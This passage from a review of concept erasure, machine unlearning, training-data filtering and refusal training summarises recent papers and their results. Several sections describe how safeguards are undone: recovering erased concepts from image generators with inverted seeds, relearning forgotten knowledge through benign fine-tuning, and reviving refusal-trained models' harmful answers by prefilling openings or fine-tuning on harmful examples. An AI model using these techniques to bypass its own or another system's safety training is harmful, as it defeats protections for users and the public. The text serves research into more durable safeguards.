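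QLEACE, the quadratic version, also gives every class the same covariances. It slowed the simple networks more than LEACE did. Swin and ConvNeXt also learned very slowly at first, but after about 16 epochs their loss suddenly dropped and ended lower than on the unedited pictures. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It also happened in plain networks with two or three layers on another dataset, CIFARNet.

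Backfiring is partly an artefact of QLEACE, which adds a new clue to the data while removing the old one. QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, so it needs the label of every picture it edits. Each pixel value lies between 0 and 255, so the original photos all fit inside a box, and QLEACE stretches and slants that box differently for ships than for frogs. A network can learn to identify the label from the shape of the box, so it may not have found a deeper pattern in the photos.

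ALF-QLEACE is a label-free version that applies the same transformation to every picture. It runs LEACE, then removes a few directions in which the classes' variances differ most. This can't add information about the label, but it leaves some of the quadratic information in place. In most of the experiments, it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, so the extra erasure had made the pictures easier to learn from. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions helps training the way rescaling the pixels does. When they rescaled the pixels first, ALF-QLEACE slowed the two simpler networks more than LEACE did and the two modern ones less, as the table shows.

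These experiments don't show what would happen if developers erased gender from a language model during training. The networks were trained to predict the erased concept itself, so the pressure to recover it was as strong as possible. That pressure would be weaker for an attribute that is only slightly useful.

### Guarding against nonlinear probes

A representation nonlinearly guards a concept if its vectors are statistically independent of the concept. The vectors then have the same distribution in every class, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can do better than a constant one.

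Scrambling the vectors would achieve this, so the difficulty is to keep everything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much can survive:

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

X is the original vector, Z the vector after erasure and A the concept. The left side is the information Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. In the product example, X holds two bits, one for each random sign. Knowing the product leaves one bit of uncertainty, so perfect erasure can keep at most one bit. Keeping x1 and discarding x2 reaches this limit, since x1 alone gives no information about the product.

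Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, looks for such a solution by projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions, choosing the projection that makes the classes' distributions match as closely as possible. Its measure of mismatch is zero only when the distributions are identical, so erasure would be complete if training reduced the measure to zero. In the product example, the only one-dimensional projections that work keep x1 or x2. A "cascaded" version runs LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone is poor at removing strong linear signals.

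The user chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep. With 50, cascaded LEOPARD reduced a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender to 54.1%, where chance is 53.5%, but accuracy on professions fell from 80.0% to 54.1%. With 150, accuracy was 55.9% on gender and 65.5% on professions. In a test on tweets, where the concept to erase was the author's race as inferred from dialect, LEOPARD removed less information about race and more about sentiment than two older nonlinear methods. A projection can only drop whole directions, so when a concept is spread nonlinearly across many of them, erasing it also removes other information.

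*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each network reduces HSIC, a measure of dependence. Roughly, HSIC measures whether some function of the vector and some function of the concept rise and fall together. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only when the vector and the concept are fully independent. Between networks, Obliviator rearranges the vectors so that useful information is easier to preserve in the next step. It can also use task labels, such as professions, to determine which information to protect.

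Akbari and colleagues tested the erased vectors with several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the highest accuracy among them. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance on all three main tasks, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance. But they kept erasing until the probes were near chance, so the amount of useful information that survived is the more informative result.

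Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reported in October that much more of it can survive. They train an encoder to turn each vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. The loss is

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets the strength of erasure. The decoder gets the label for free, so z doesn't need to contain the concept, but it does need to contain everything else. In the product example, the encoder can keep z = x1, and the decoder recovers x2 by multiplying x1 by the product. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of c, then z keeps as much information as any erased vector could.

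The table compares the methods on the BERT biographies. The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, and the probes may differ between the two papers.

| Method | Gender accuracy, nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
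| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder's advantage extends beyond BERT. On vectors from a DeepSeek model, it kept 76% profession accuracy with gender accuracy at about 57%, while Obliviator kept between 50% and 70% profession accuracy. On vectors from a small Llama model, the autoencoder kept about 81% profession accuracy, but gender accuracy stayed at about 63%, well above chance.

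None of these methods guarantees that a particular trained eraser has removed the concept. A guarantee would require LEOPARD's loss to reach zero, Obliviator's HSIC to be zero for the whole population and not just a sample, and the autoencoder to achieve both perfect reconstruction and exact independence. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not meet these conditions. LEACE's guarantee is firmer because its formula always makes the means equal on the data used to fit it, but the guarantee covers only linear predictors. Against stronger probes, developers have to rely on experimental results, which are only as reliable as the probes used. A later section covers how to choose probes.

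### Why a correlated concept costs something to erase

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, where 90% of the women are nurses and 10% are surgeons, while 90% of the men are surgeons and 10% are nurses. If the original vectors encode everyone's profession perfectly, anyone can use them to guess gender correctly 90% of the time from profession alone, even if the vectors contain nothing else about gender.

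If an eraser makes the vectors fully independent of gender, a classifier that uses them has to label the same share of women and men as nurses. Otherwise its labels would carry information about gender. Since 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, a classifier that labels half of each group as nurses gets at least 40% of each group wrong. Its accuracy can't exceed 60%, and choosing a different share doesn't help. No such eraser can avoid this loss, because it comes from the correlation between gender and occupation in the data.

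Linear erasure is a weaker requirement, but it can fail in another way. Suppose the vector contains two numbers, job (1 for nurse, 0 for surgeon) and gender (1 for woman, 0 for man). LEACE leaves only one quantity, job − 0.8 × gender, which averages 0.1 for both women and men.

| Group | Share of people | Job before erasure | What LEACE leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
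| Male surgeons | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Male nurses | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeons | 5% | 0 | −0.8 |

The two largest groups, female nurses and male surgeons, used to be 1 apart and are now 0.2 apart, so a little noise would make a classifier confuse them. But anyone who knows a person's profession can still tell their gender from the remaining number, since female nurses score 0.2 and male nurses score 1.

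*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. To hide gender within each profession, a linear score would need the same average, n, for female and male nurses and the same average, s, for female and male surgeons. Women would then average 0.9n + 0.1s and men 0.1n + 0.9s, a difference of 0.8(n − s). Linear guardedness requires that difference to be zero, so n must equal s, and the score no longer separates nurses from surgeons. Whenever a binary task and a binary concept are correlated, a linear eraser must either lose the linear signal for the task or leave the concept readable among people with the same task label.

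This probably explains an awkward result in *LEACE*. Before erasure, the profession classifier recognised women and men in the same profession at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198. LEACE reduced the gap to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, its accuracy rose slightly, to 78.1%, and the gap rose to 0.158. Retraining undid about two-thirds of the improvement, even though linear probes on the same vectors could predict gender no better than chance.

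He and colleagues found similar leakage in practice. They tested four vision models on 85 pairs of attributes in photos of celebrities, and in every model LEACE left some of the concept readable within task groups. They also studied chest X-rays, where the permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. The erased vectors alone predicted the tubes less accurately than the diagnosis alone, and they would have passed an ordinary audit. But they still carried information about the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

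Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the means within each diagnosis separately. It recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for collapsed lungs had lost under LEACE, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. TC-LEACE is not designed to hide information about chest tubes that can be inferred from the diagnosis. That seems reasonable for a hospital whose partners are allowed to predict the diagnosis anyway, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the vectors to contain no information about the concept.

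Some of the loss of accuracy comes from the model, though, and developers can reduce that part. A model may use the same directions for gender and profession even where the two are unrelated. Akbari and colleagues found that with profession labels, Obliviator could erase gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions, while erasing it from BERT's caused a larger loss. They conclude that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned more than it reflects the world. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, separated the concept from the task before running existing erasers. Accuracy on the group with the worst results rose by about 22 points on average, with a similar amount of the concept left in the vectors.

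Better erasers can't prevent the rest of the damage, which is the loss of information tied to the concept. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gave each example three hidden numbers and gradually tied one of them to the concept. Their autoencoder kept a nonlinear probe for the concept at chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly readable, but the tied one became harder to recover as its connection with the concept grew stronger.

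### Erasure in image generators

A text-to-image model starts from random noise, called a seed, and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Developers have tried to erase nudity, copyrighted characters and the styles of particular artists from such models. They usually adjust the weights so that the prompt "Van Gogh" no longer produces an image in Van Gogh's style. This breaks the link between a word and a kind of picture, but the model may still be able to generate such pictures.

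Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, tested nine such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open model. The erased concepts included nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Starting from pictures of each concept, they ran the erased model backwards to find seeds that would reproduce them. For every method they found seeds that recreated the pictures well, and many of these seeds were about as likely to occur as those of unrelated pictures. A single picture could also have many different seeds.

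The attack requires the model's weights and a copy of the target picture, so it doesn't show that an ordinary user could produce erased content by accident. It is also weaker evidence that the model remembers the concept than it seems, because the search starts from the finished picture. The seed may contain much of the detail, and a model that had never seen a parachute might reproduce one the same way. Rusanovsky and colleagues compared the erased models with the original, which had learned every concept. A control model never trained on the erased concept would have made the result easier to interpret.

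A year later, erasure methods still had the same weakness. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that existing methods worked well against text prompts but mostly failed against recovered seeds and learned embeddings, which are artificial "words" trained to call up a concept. When attackers had the weights, the erased concept came back more than 90% of the time. The paper also introduces a defence that locates the concept while the model generates an image and disturbs that part of the image. The defence doesn't change the weights, so it hides the concept without removing it.

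Newer methods try to erase more than a keyword. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) represents a concept by a varied set of descriptions and reports much stronger resistance to attempts to recover it. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) target the image generation process. They edit pictures to remove only the concept, then train the model to steer toward the edited version where it would have drawn the original. This addresses the right problem, since earlier attacks worked by bypassing the text. But a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, as when learned embeddings succeeded against models that had passed tests with text prompts.

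## Making a model unlearn knowledge

Unlike concept erasure, which targets an attribute such as gender, unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private details, the text of a novel or facts that could help someone build a weapon. The aim is a model like one that was never trained on the material. With most current methods, the model stops giving the answers, but a little more training, sometimes on unrelated text, can bring them back much faster than a new model could learn them.

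### Three unlearning objectives

Developers could remove unwanted knowledge by deleting the relevant material from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. Researchers call the result an oracle, or a retrained model. But retraining a large model is expensive, and developers would have to find every relevant passage among hundreds of millions of documents. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model. They use a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and usually a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should keep.

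In ordinary training, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. **Gradient ascent** reverses this on the forget set and pushes the loss up. On its own it tends to damage everything else the model knows, so a common version called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write the combined objective, which training minimises, as

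L = −L_forget + L_retain

Gradient ascent can keep raising the loss indefinitely, because −log p has no upper limit. Lee and colleagues applied it to a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, to make it forget Korean. The loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35.1, while the loss on English rose only from 4.9 to 5.1. When they trained the model to give every token the same probability, the loss on Korean stopped at about 12.4. Gradient ascent had therefore made the model far worse at predicting Korean than random guessing. A model can reach such a high loss just by learning never to write Korean characters, while keeping all its knowledge of Korean grammar and vocabulary.

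**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, treats the forgotten answer as the losing side of a preference comparison that has no winning side. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the model now gives to the whole answer, p₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and β controls how quickly the push against the answer fades. The push starts as strong as in gradient ascent and weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it has fallen to 40% of its starting strength once the answer is a million times less likely than it was originally. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, note that NPO damages models more gradually than gradient ascent does, but that its push never reaches zero and has no well-defined end point.

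**Representation misdirection**, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity:

L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

The first term pushes the activity at chosen layers towards a random direction whenever the model reads forget-set text. The second keeps the activity on retain-set text close to that of the original model.

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU can all suppress an answer without deleting what produces it. The losses for gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the answer's probability, so any change that lowers this probability can satisfy them, including a small one just before the output. RMU acts on the model's internal activations, but it only has to divert them at a few layers. Earlier layers may still recognise the topic, and later layers may still be able to output the facts if they receive the right activations.

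### Matching a model that never learned

Lee and colleagues tested the best possible objective for a method that works on outputs. They trained an oracle model on English only, then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's probabilities for every token, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were almost the same.

They also trained a second student to copy the oracle, starting from random weights. They then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and took the fastest recovery at each point. The student that started as the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction,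 and got the same result.

The two students gave nearly identical answers before this last step, so the difference in speed must come from what their weights still held. The models had only 100 million and 300 million weights, and the forgotten skill made up a large part of their training. But the experiment is strong evidence that even perfect behaviour on the tested text can't establish that a skill has been removed.

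### How one number can hide a feature

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network small enough that they could trace how this happens. It is an autoencoder whose encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers and whose decoder rebuilds all 16 from them. Each feature is present 10% of the time. Because 16 features share four numbers, some of them overlap. In the main experiments, features A and B point in opposite directions, so the presence of B raises B's score and the presence of A lowers it.

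To suppress B, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on the square of B's output to the ordinary reconstruction error. They froze the encoder, so training could change only the decoder. For each feature, the decoder adds a constant called a bias to the score, then replaces any negative result with zero. A very negative bias therefore makes the output zero whatever the score is.

The invented numbers below show what this does. Suppression sets B's bias to −0.8, and its original value was −0.1.

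| Input | Score for B | Output after suppression | Output with bias restored | Output if the minus sign is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A only | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

After suppression, all three inputs give zero, and the model appears to have forgotten B. But the scores haven't changed, and restoring the bias makes the output respond to B again.

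The last column shows why a rise in output isn't enough to show recovery. One way to try to expose the hidden score is to take the absolute value of the result. B's output then rises for every input, but it rises most when only A is present, and it is the lowest of the three for the input containing B. A test that used only inputs containing B would wrongly count this as recovered knowledge.

The real networks behaved the same way. Samanta and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without it, so a score of 0.5 is chance. The score was about 0.85 before suppression and averaged 0.505 across 100 networks afterwards. Restoring the single bias raised it to 0.815. The sign-dropping repair scored 0.159, much worse than chance.

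Even the successful repair was partial. With the threshold set to allow about 1% false alarms, the networks detected B in only 35.5% of the inputs that contained it. The repair also relied on a saved copy of the old bias and worked poorly in a deeper network, where the detection score reached only 0.538.

When the encoder could also learn during suppression, the same repair gave only 0.501, and a linear probe of the four numbers scored 0.511. A more flexible probe, made of many small decision trees, still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the four numbers cut that probe's score to 0.502, so the surviving trace of B was faint. The trace is also hard to interpret, because B is one of the inputs and an encoder with random weights would probably pass on some trace of it too.

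Surprisingly, the penalty on B removed little of B's signal from the encoder. Samanta and colleagues started again from the suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B. The strength of B's signal in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they trained only B's output, it stayed at about 0.176. B was independent of the other features, so its signal disturbed their reconstruction without helping it, and training removed the disturbance. When they set B to zero in every input, there was no disturbance and the signal didn't weaken.

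Real knowledge is rarely so independent. Facts about a virus help a model predict ordinary biology, so training on a retain set may preserve them. Samanta and colleagues don't show that language models unlearn in this way, but they do show that a network can keep knowledge that no longer appears in its output.

### Why unrelated training restores knowledge

A developer can bring back forgotten material without training on it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen et al., 2026) studied this in two-layer networks. Each network learned a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and had to answer yes whenever at least one clause was true. Each clause stands for a piece of knowledge, and people can read directly from the weights which neurons detect it.

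Kodama and colleagues erased a clause in three ways, tuning each method so that the network never recognised that clause but still recognised the others. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, called a task vector, they trained a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original network. For the third, they trained a new network from random weights to copy the old one, using only data without the clause.

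They then trained the erased networks further and counted the clause as recovered when a network recognised it 80% of the time. The table gives the median number of epochs to recovery among runs that recovered, with the share of runs that recovered within 60 epochs in brackets. The first column is for clauses with separate inputs.

| Erasure method | Further training on the erased clause | On other clauses, separate inputs | On other clauses, shared inputs |
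|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (100%) | 37 (46%) | 25 (83%) |
| Task vector | 10 (100%) | 14 (83%) | 6 (100%) |
| New network | 17 (100%) | none recovered | 59 (6%) |

Gradient ascent and task vectors left the weights almost the same as in the original network, which makes the quick recovery less surprising. The new networks' weights did not resemble the original's, and training on other clauses almost never restored the erased one. Recovery was more common when clauses shared inputs, presumably because training on one clause then adjusts weights that the other uses.

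Kodama and colleagues also tested whether further training reversed the erasure or just changed the weights randomly until the clause happened to work again. For each neuron and clause, they measured how much of the weight change during recovery lay along the same line as the change during erasure. For the erased clause, after training on unrelated clauses, the average was between 98% and 100% for both gradient ascent and the task vector. Random changes would give roughly 30% to 40% for clauses of this size. By this measure, almost all of the recovery reversed the erasure.

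That figure probably overstates the case, though. The inputs in a clause are interchangeable, so almost any training will tend to raise or lower their weights together, which produces a high percentage by itself. The measure also doesn't distinguish weights that moved back towards the original from weights that moved further away. The return of the clause suggests that they moved back, but the 80% threshold doesn't count false alarms, so some of the apparent recovery could come from answering yes more often, as Samanta and colleagues' networks show. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same training rarely made the new networks recognise the clause.

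### Sentence form and benign relearning

In benign relearning, harmless further training makes a language model recover forgotten content. Earlier work explained this by topic. For example, a model that has forgotten a passage of *Harry Potter* might recover it after training on text about Harry. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that sentence form matters more than topic.

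One of the earlier comparisons had trained models for different numbers of steps on different topics. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every topic, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the *Harry Potter* test, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry did.

The main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors. The researchers made a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model unlearn ten of them, then tried to recover those authors' names with two kinds of harmless data. The first kind contained other questions about the same people, such as where an author was born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the forgotten questions.

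In one comparison, training on the questions about the same people recovered none of the names after 47 steps. Training on the similarly worded questions about other people recovered 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23. A model retrained without the ten authors produced none of the names after training on either set, which confirms that the data didn't give them away. The percentages are rough because there were only about ten names, but the pattern held for three unlearning methods.

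This happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the opening of the sentence rather than the name. Every forgotten answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", and making that opening unlikely was enough to stop the answer. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Further training on similar sentences makes the opening likely again, and the name follows. This is much like restoring the bias in the autoencoder.

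Their remedy is to rewrite the forget set's questions in many different forms before unlearning. This forces training to suppress the names, because no single form accounts for all the examples. With this change, supplying the opening recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later. Similarly worded questions stopped recovering names after 50 steps. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

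But the relearning test may have been too easy for the new method. It used questions in the original wording, which no longer resembled the questions the model had unlearned. If knowledge returns because the relearning questions are similar in form to the unlearned ones, a harder test would use questions about other authors in the same varied forms as the new forget set.

### What high unlearning scores measure

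Newer methods score well on standard benchmarks, but most of these scores measure the model's outputs. BLADE, a method from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, trains the model to be uncertain about each token it should forget and stops once the model is uncertain enough. It also repairs the model's other knowledge before each forgetting step. On TOFU, the overall score combines the model's remaining usefulness with how unlikely it is to give the forgotten answers. BLADE scored at least 0.800 on a model with about one billion weights, however many authors in the benchmark the model had to forget. The strongest rival, PDU, scored 0.690 when the model had to forget 1% of them.

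The retrained model scored only 0.655 on that test. It had never seen the forgotten authors, but it still got some credit for answers about them, probably because the answers repeat words from the questions. So BLADE scored higher than the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate. The benchmark rewards a model for being less likely to give the right answer than a model that never learned it, which requires suppressing the answer.

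BLADE also leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable modules called adapters. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage because developers can undo an unlearning request by switching the adapters off. As long as the adapters remain separate, the method by design hides the knowledge without removing it from the original weights.

The ranking also changes with the test. On the MUSE benchmark, BLADE did best at forgetting *Harry Potter* books, with a score of 0.818, while PDU did best at forgetting BBC news articles. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues made the set of news articles four times larger, or made four unlearning requests in a row, BLADE's performance stayed stable but that of the strongest competing method collapsed.

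Models that handle images have the same problem with hidden knowledge. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods for making a small Qwen model forget the faces of three of ten celebrities. They tested the results with hints in the prompt and with further training, either on pictures of the forgotten people or on different but related pictures. Many methods failed these tests, and Lin and colleagues conclude that current methods often hide knowledge. When they trained on pictures of the forgotten people, they used the original model's answers as labels, so only a quick return of the names is evidence that the knowledge was hidden.

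The form of the question mattered here too. Lin and colleagues report that methods that change only the model's image-processing part tend to do better on yes-or-no questions than those that change the whole model. A model may stop naming something in a picture but still confirm that it is there.

### Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs

The oracle experiment suggests a way around the problem, because the student with random weights had no hidden Korean to recover. Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model, the kind that relearns quickly. They then distilled this model into a student with random weights, meaning they trained the student to copy its outputs. The students relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

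This works because the student never receives the teacher's weights, where some of the knowledge remains. It learns only from the teacher's outputs, where unlearning has suppressed that knowledge, so it can still pick up whatever the outputs contain. In the arithmetic task, RMU produced a poor teacher, which still solved 6.8% of the problems it was supposed to forget and only 62% of those it was supposed to retain. Its student resisted relearning less well than the others.

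Training a student from scratch costs nearly as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is random noise and β sets its size. When α is 0 the unlearned model stays as it is, and when α and β are both 1 nothing remains of it. Raising α made the model slower to relearn but more expensive to repair. On Korean, resistance grew roughly in line with the computing cost.

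At its strongest, UNDO produced a model about as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. That saving is modest, but the saving in labelling is larger. People had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, while retraining would require them to check all of it. Companies that already distil their models to make them cheaper to run could unlearn first and get most of this benefit at little extra cost.

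The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and tested it on WMDP, a benchmark whose questions serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. UNDO made relearning slower in every case. But the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced forgetting and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. That is plausible, but they haven't shown that a longer repair would fix it.

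### Filtering the data before training

Developers who know in advance what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They worked on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, so developers can't recall a flawed model after release.

Their filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two words from a blocklist, which is more than 90% of documents. The second is a small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, that selects which of the remaining documents to remove. This stage used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model.

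O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the weapons-related questions and about as well on other subjects.

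The filtered models also resisted further training on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, diverts the model's internal activity on unwanted topics. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. This is what we would expect from the combinatorial study, because a filtered model has no erasure to reverse and has to learn the subject from the beginning.

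Filtering has other weaknesses. The filtered models could still answer correctly when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The ability then came from the prompt instead of the weights, and a model that can search the web may find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model reduced this problem, but every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined further training with passages containing the answers. Filtering also can't help with a model that developers have already trained, and a strict blocklist removes harmless biology text too.

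The measurements also have limits. The models were much weaker than leading ones, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them only with factual questions, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used versions that were harder to game, but these may not have solved the problem. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, scores often went up. They suspect the models had learned enough of the style of biology to guess better.

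Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up those tendencies from almost anywhere.

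## Training a model to refuse or to stop a behaviour

Filtering the training data doesn't reliably stop a model from going along with harmful requests, so developers usually train the finished model to decline them. They use similar methods to stop other unwanted behaviour that they discover late. These methods work well in the situations that training covers, but a different opening, a little more training or a different kind of task can bring the behaviour back.

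### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually starts with fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with written refusals. Developers then train on preferences, either with a reward model or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without one. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same request, one good and one bad, and minimises

−log σ(β × (r_good − r_bad))

Here r = log(p/p₀), where p is an answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before this training. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely or the harmful answer becomes less likely.

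The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here is" 60% of the time and gives real help in half of those replies, so it helps in 30% of cases. If training reduced the opening to 0.1% and changed nothing else, the model would help in only 0.05% of cases. But anyone who could put that opening into the model's reply would still get help half the time.

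### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training of the open-weight Llama 2 and Gemma models had worked largely by changing how their replies begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in reply to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Its base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%. For the base Gemma model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model without safety training will usually continue a refusal that has been started for it, so training can prevent most harmful answers by teaching the model to start one.

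To see what safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues gave the base and safety-trained models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Yoon and colleagues used the same method to recover names that models had been trained to forget.

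Further training undid the refusals just as easily. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Even fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4%.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than after giving half the instructions for a bomb. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, and once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, where a penalty could teach it to stop.

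Qi and colleagues therefore constructed such examples. Each began with a harmful request and up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switched to a refusal. After fine-tuning on 256 of these, mixed with ordinary instructions, Llama completed only 2.8% of harmful answers when given the first five tokens and 4.5% when given the first 40. Attacks that search for a string of text to add to the request still succeeded 19.0% of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6%. These are large improvements, but the openings used in testing were all shorter than the longest ones in training, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still make the model comply with harmful requests.

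They also tried a loss that resists changes to the first five tokens during later fine-tuning. With this loss, training on the 100 harmful examples led to harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use this loss, but people who download the weights can fine-tune without it.

How shallow the effect is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged version. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer further into a harmful answer, and are much easier to read if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So a model can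 continue a harmful answer even though it has the information needed to stop.

### Toxic components that stay in the network

An earlier study looked for the suppressed behaviour in the weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model, less likely to write insults and obscenities. Part of each layer in this model computes a sum

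m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the layer's input, kᵢ determines which inputs switch component i on, and vᵢ is what the component adds to the output. In some components, vᵢ makes swear words more likely.

DPO reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.208, but these toxic components hardly changed. Small changes to many earlier weights had shifted x, so the components activated less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied kᵢ by ten for just seven of the components, toxicity rose back to 0.458, with no loss of fluency.

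This shows that the components can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that they explain how DPO works, because multiplying a component's response to its input by ten may overpower DPO's change without reversing it.

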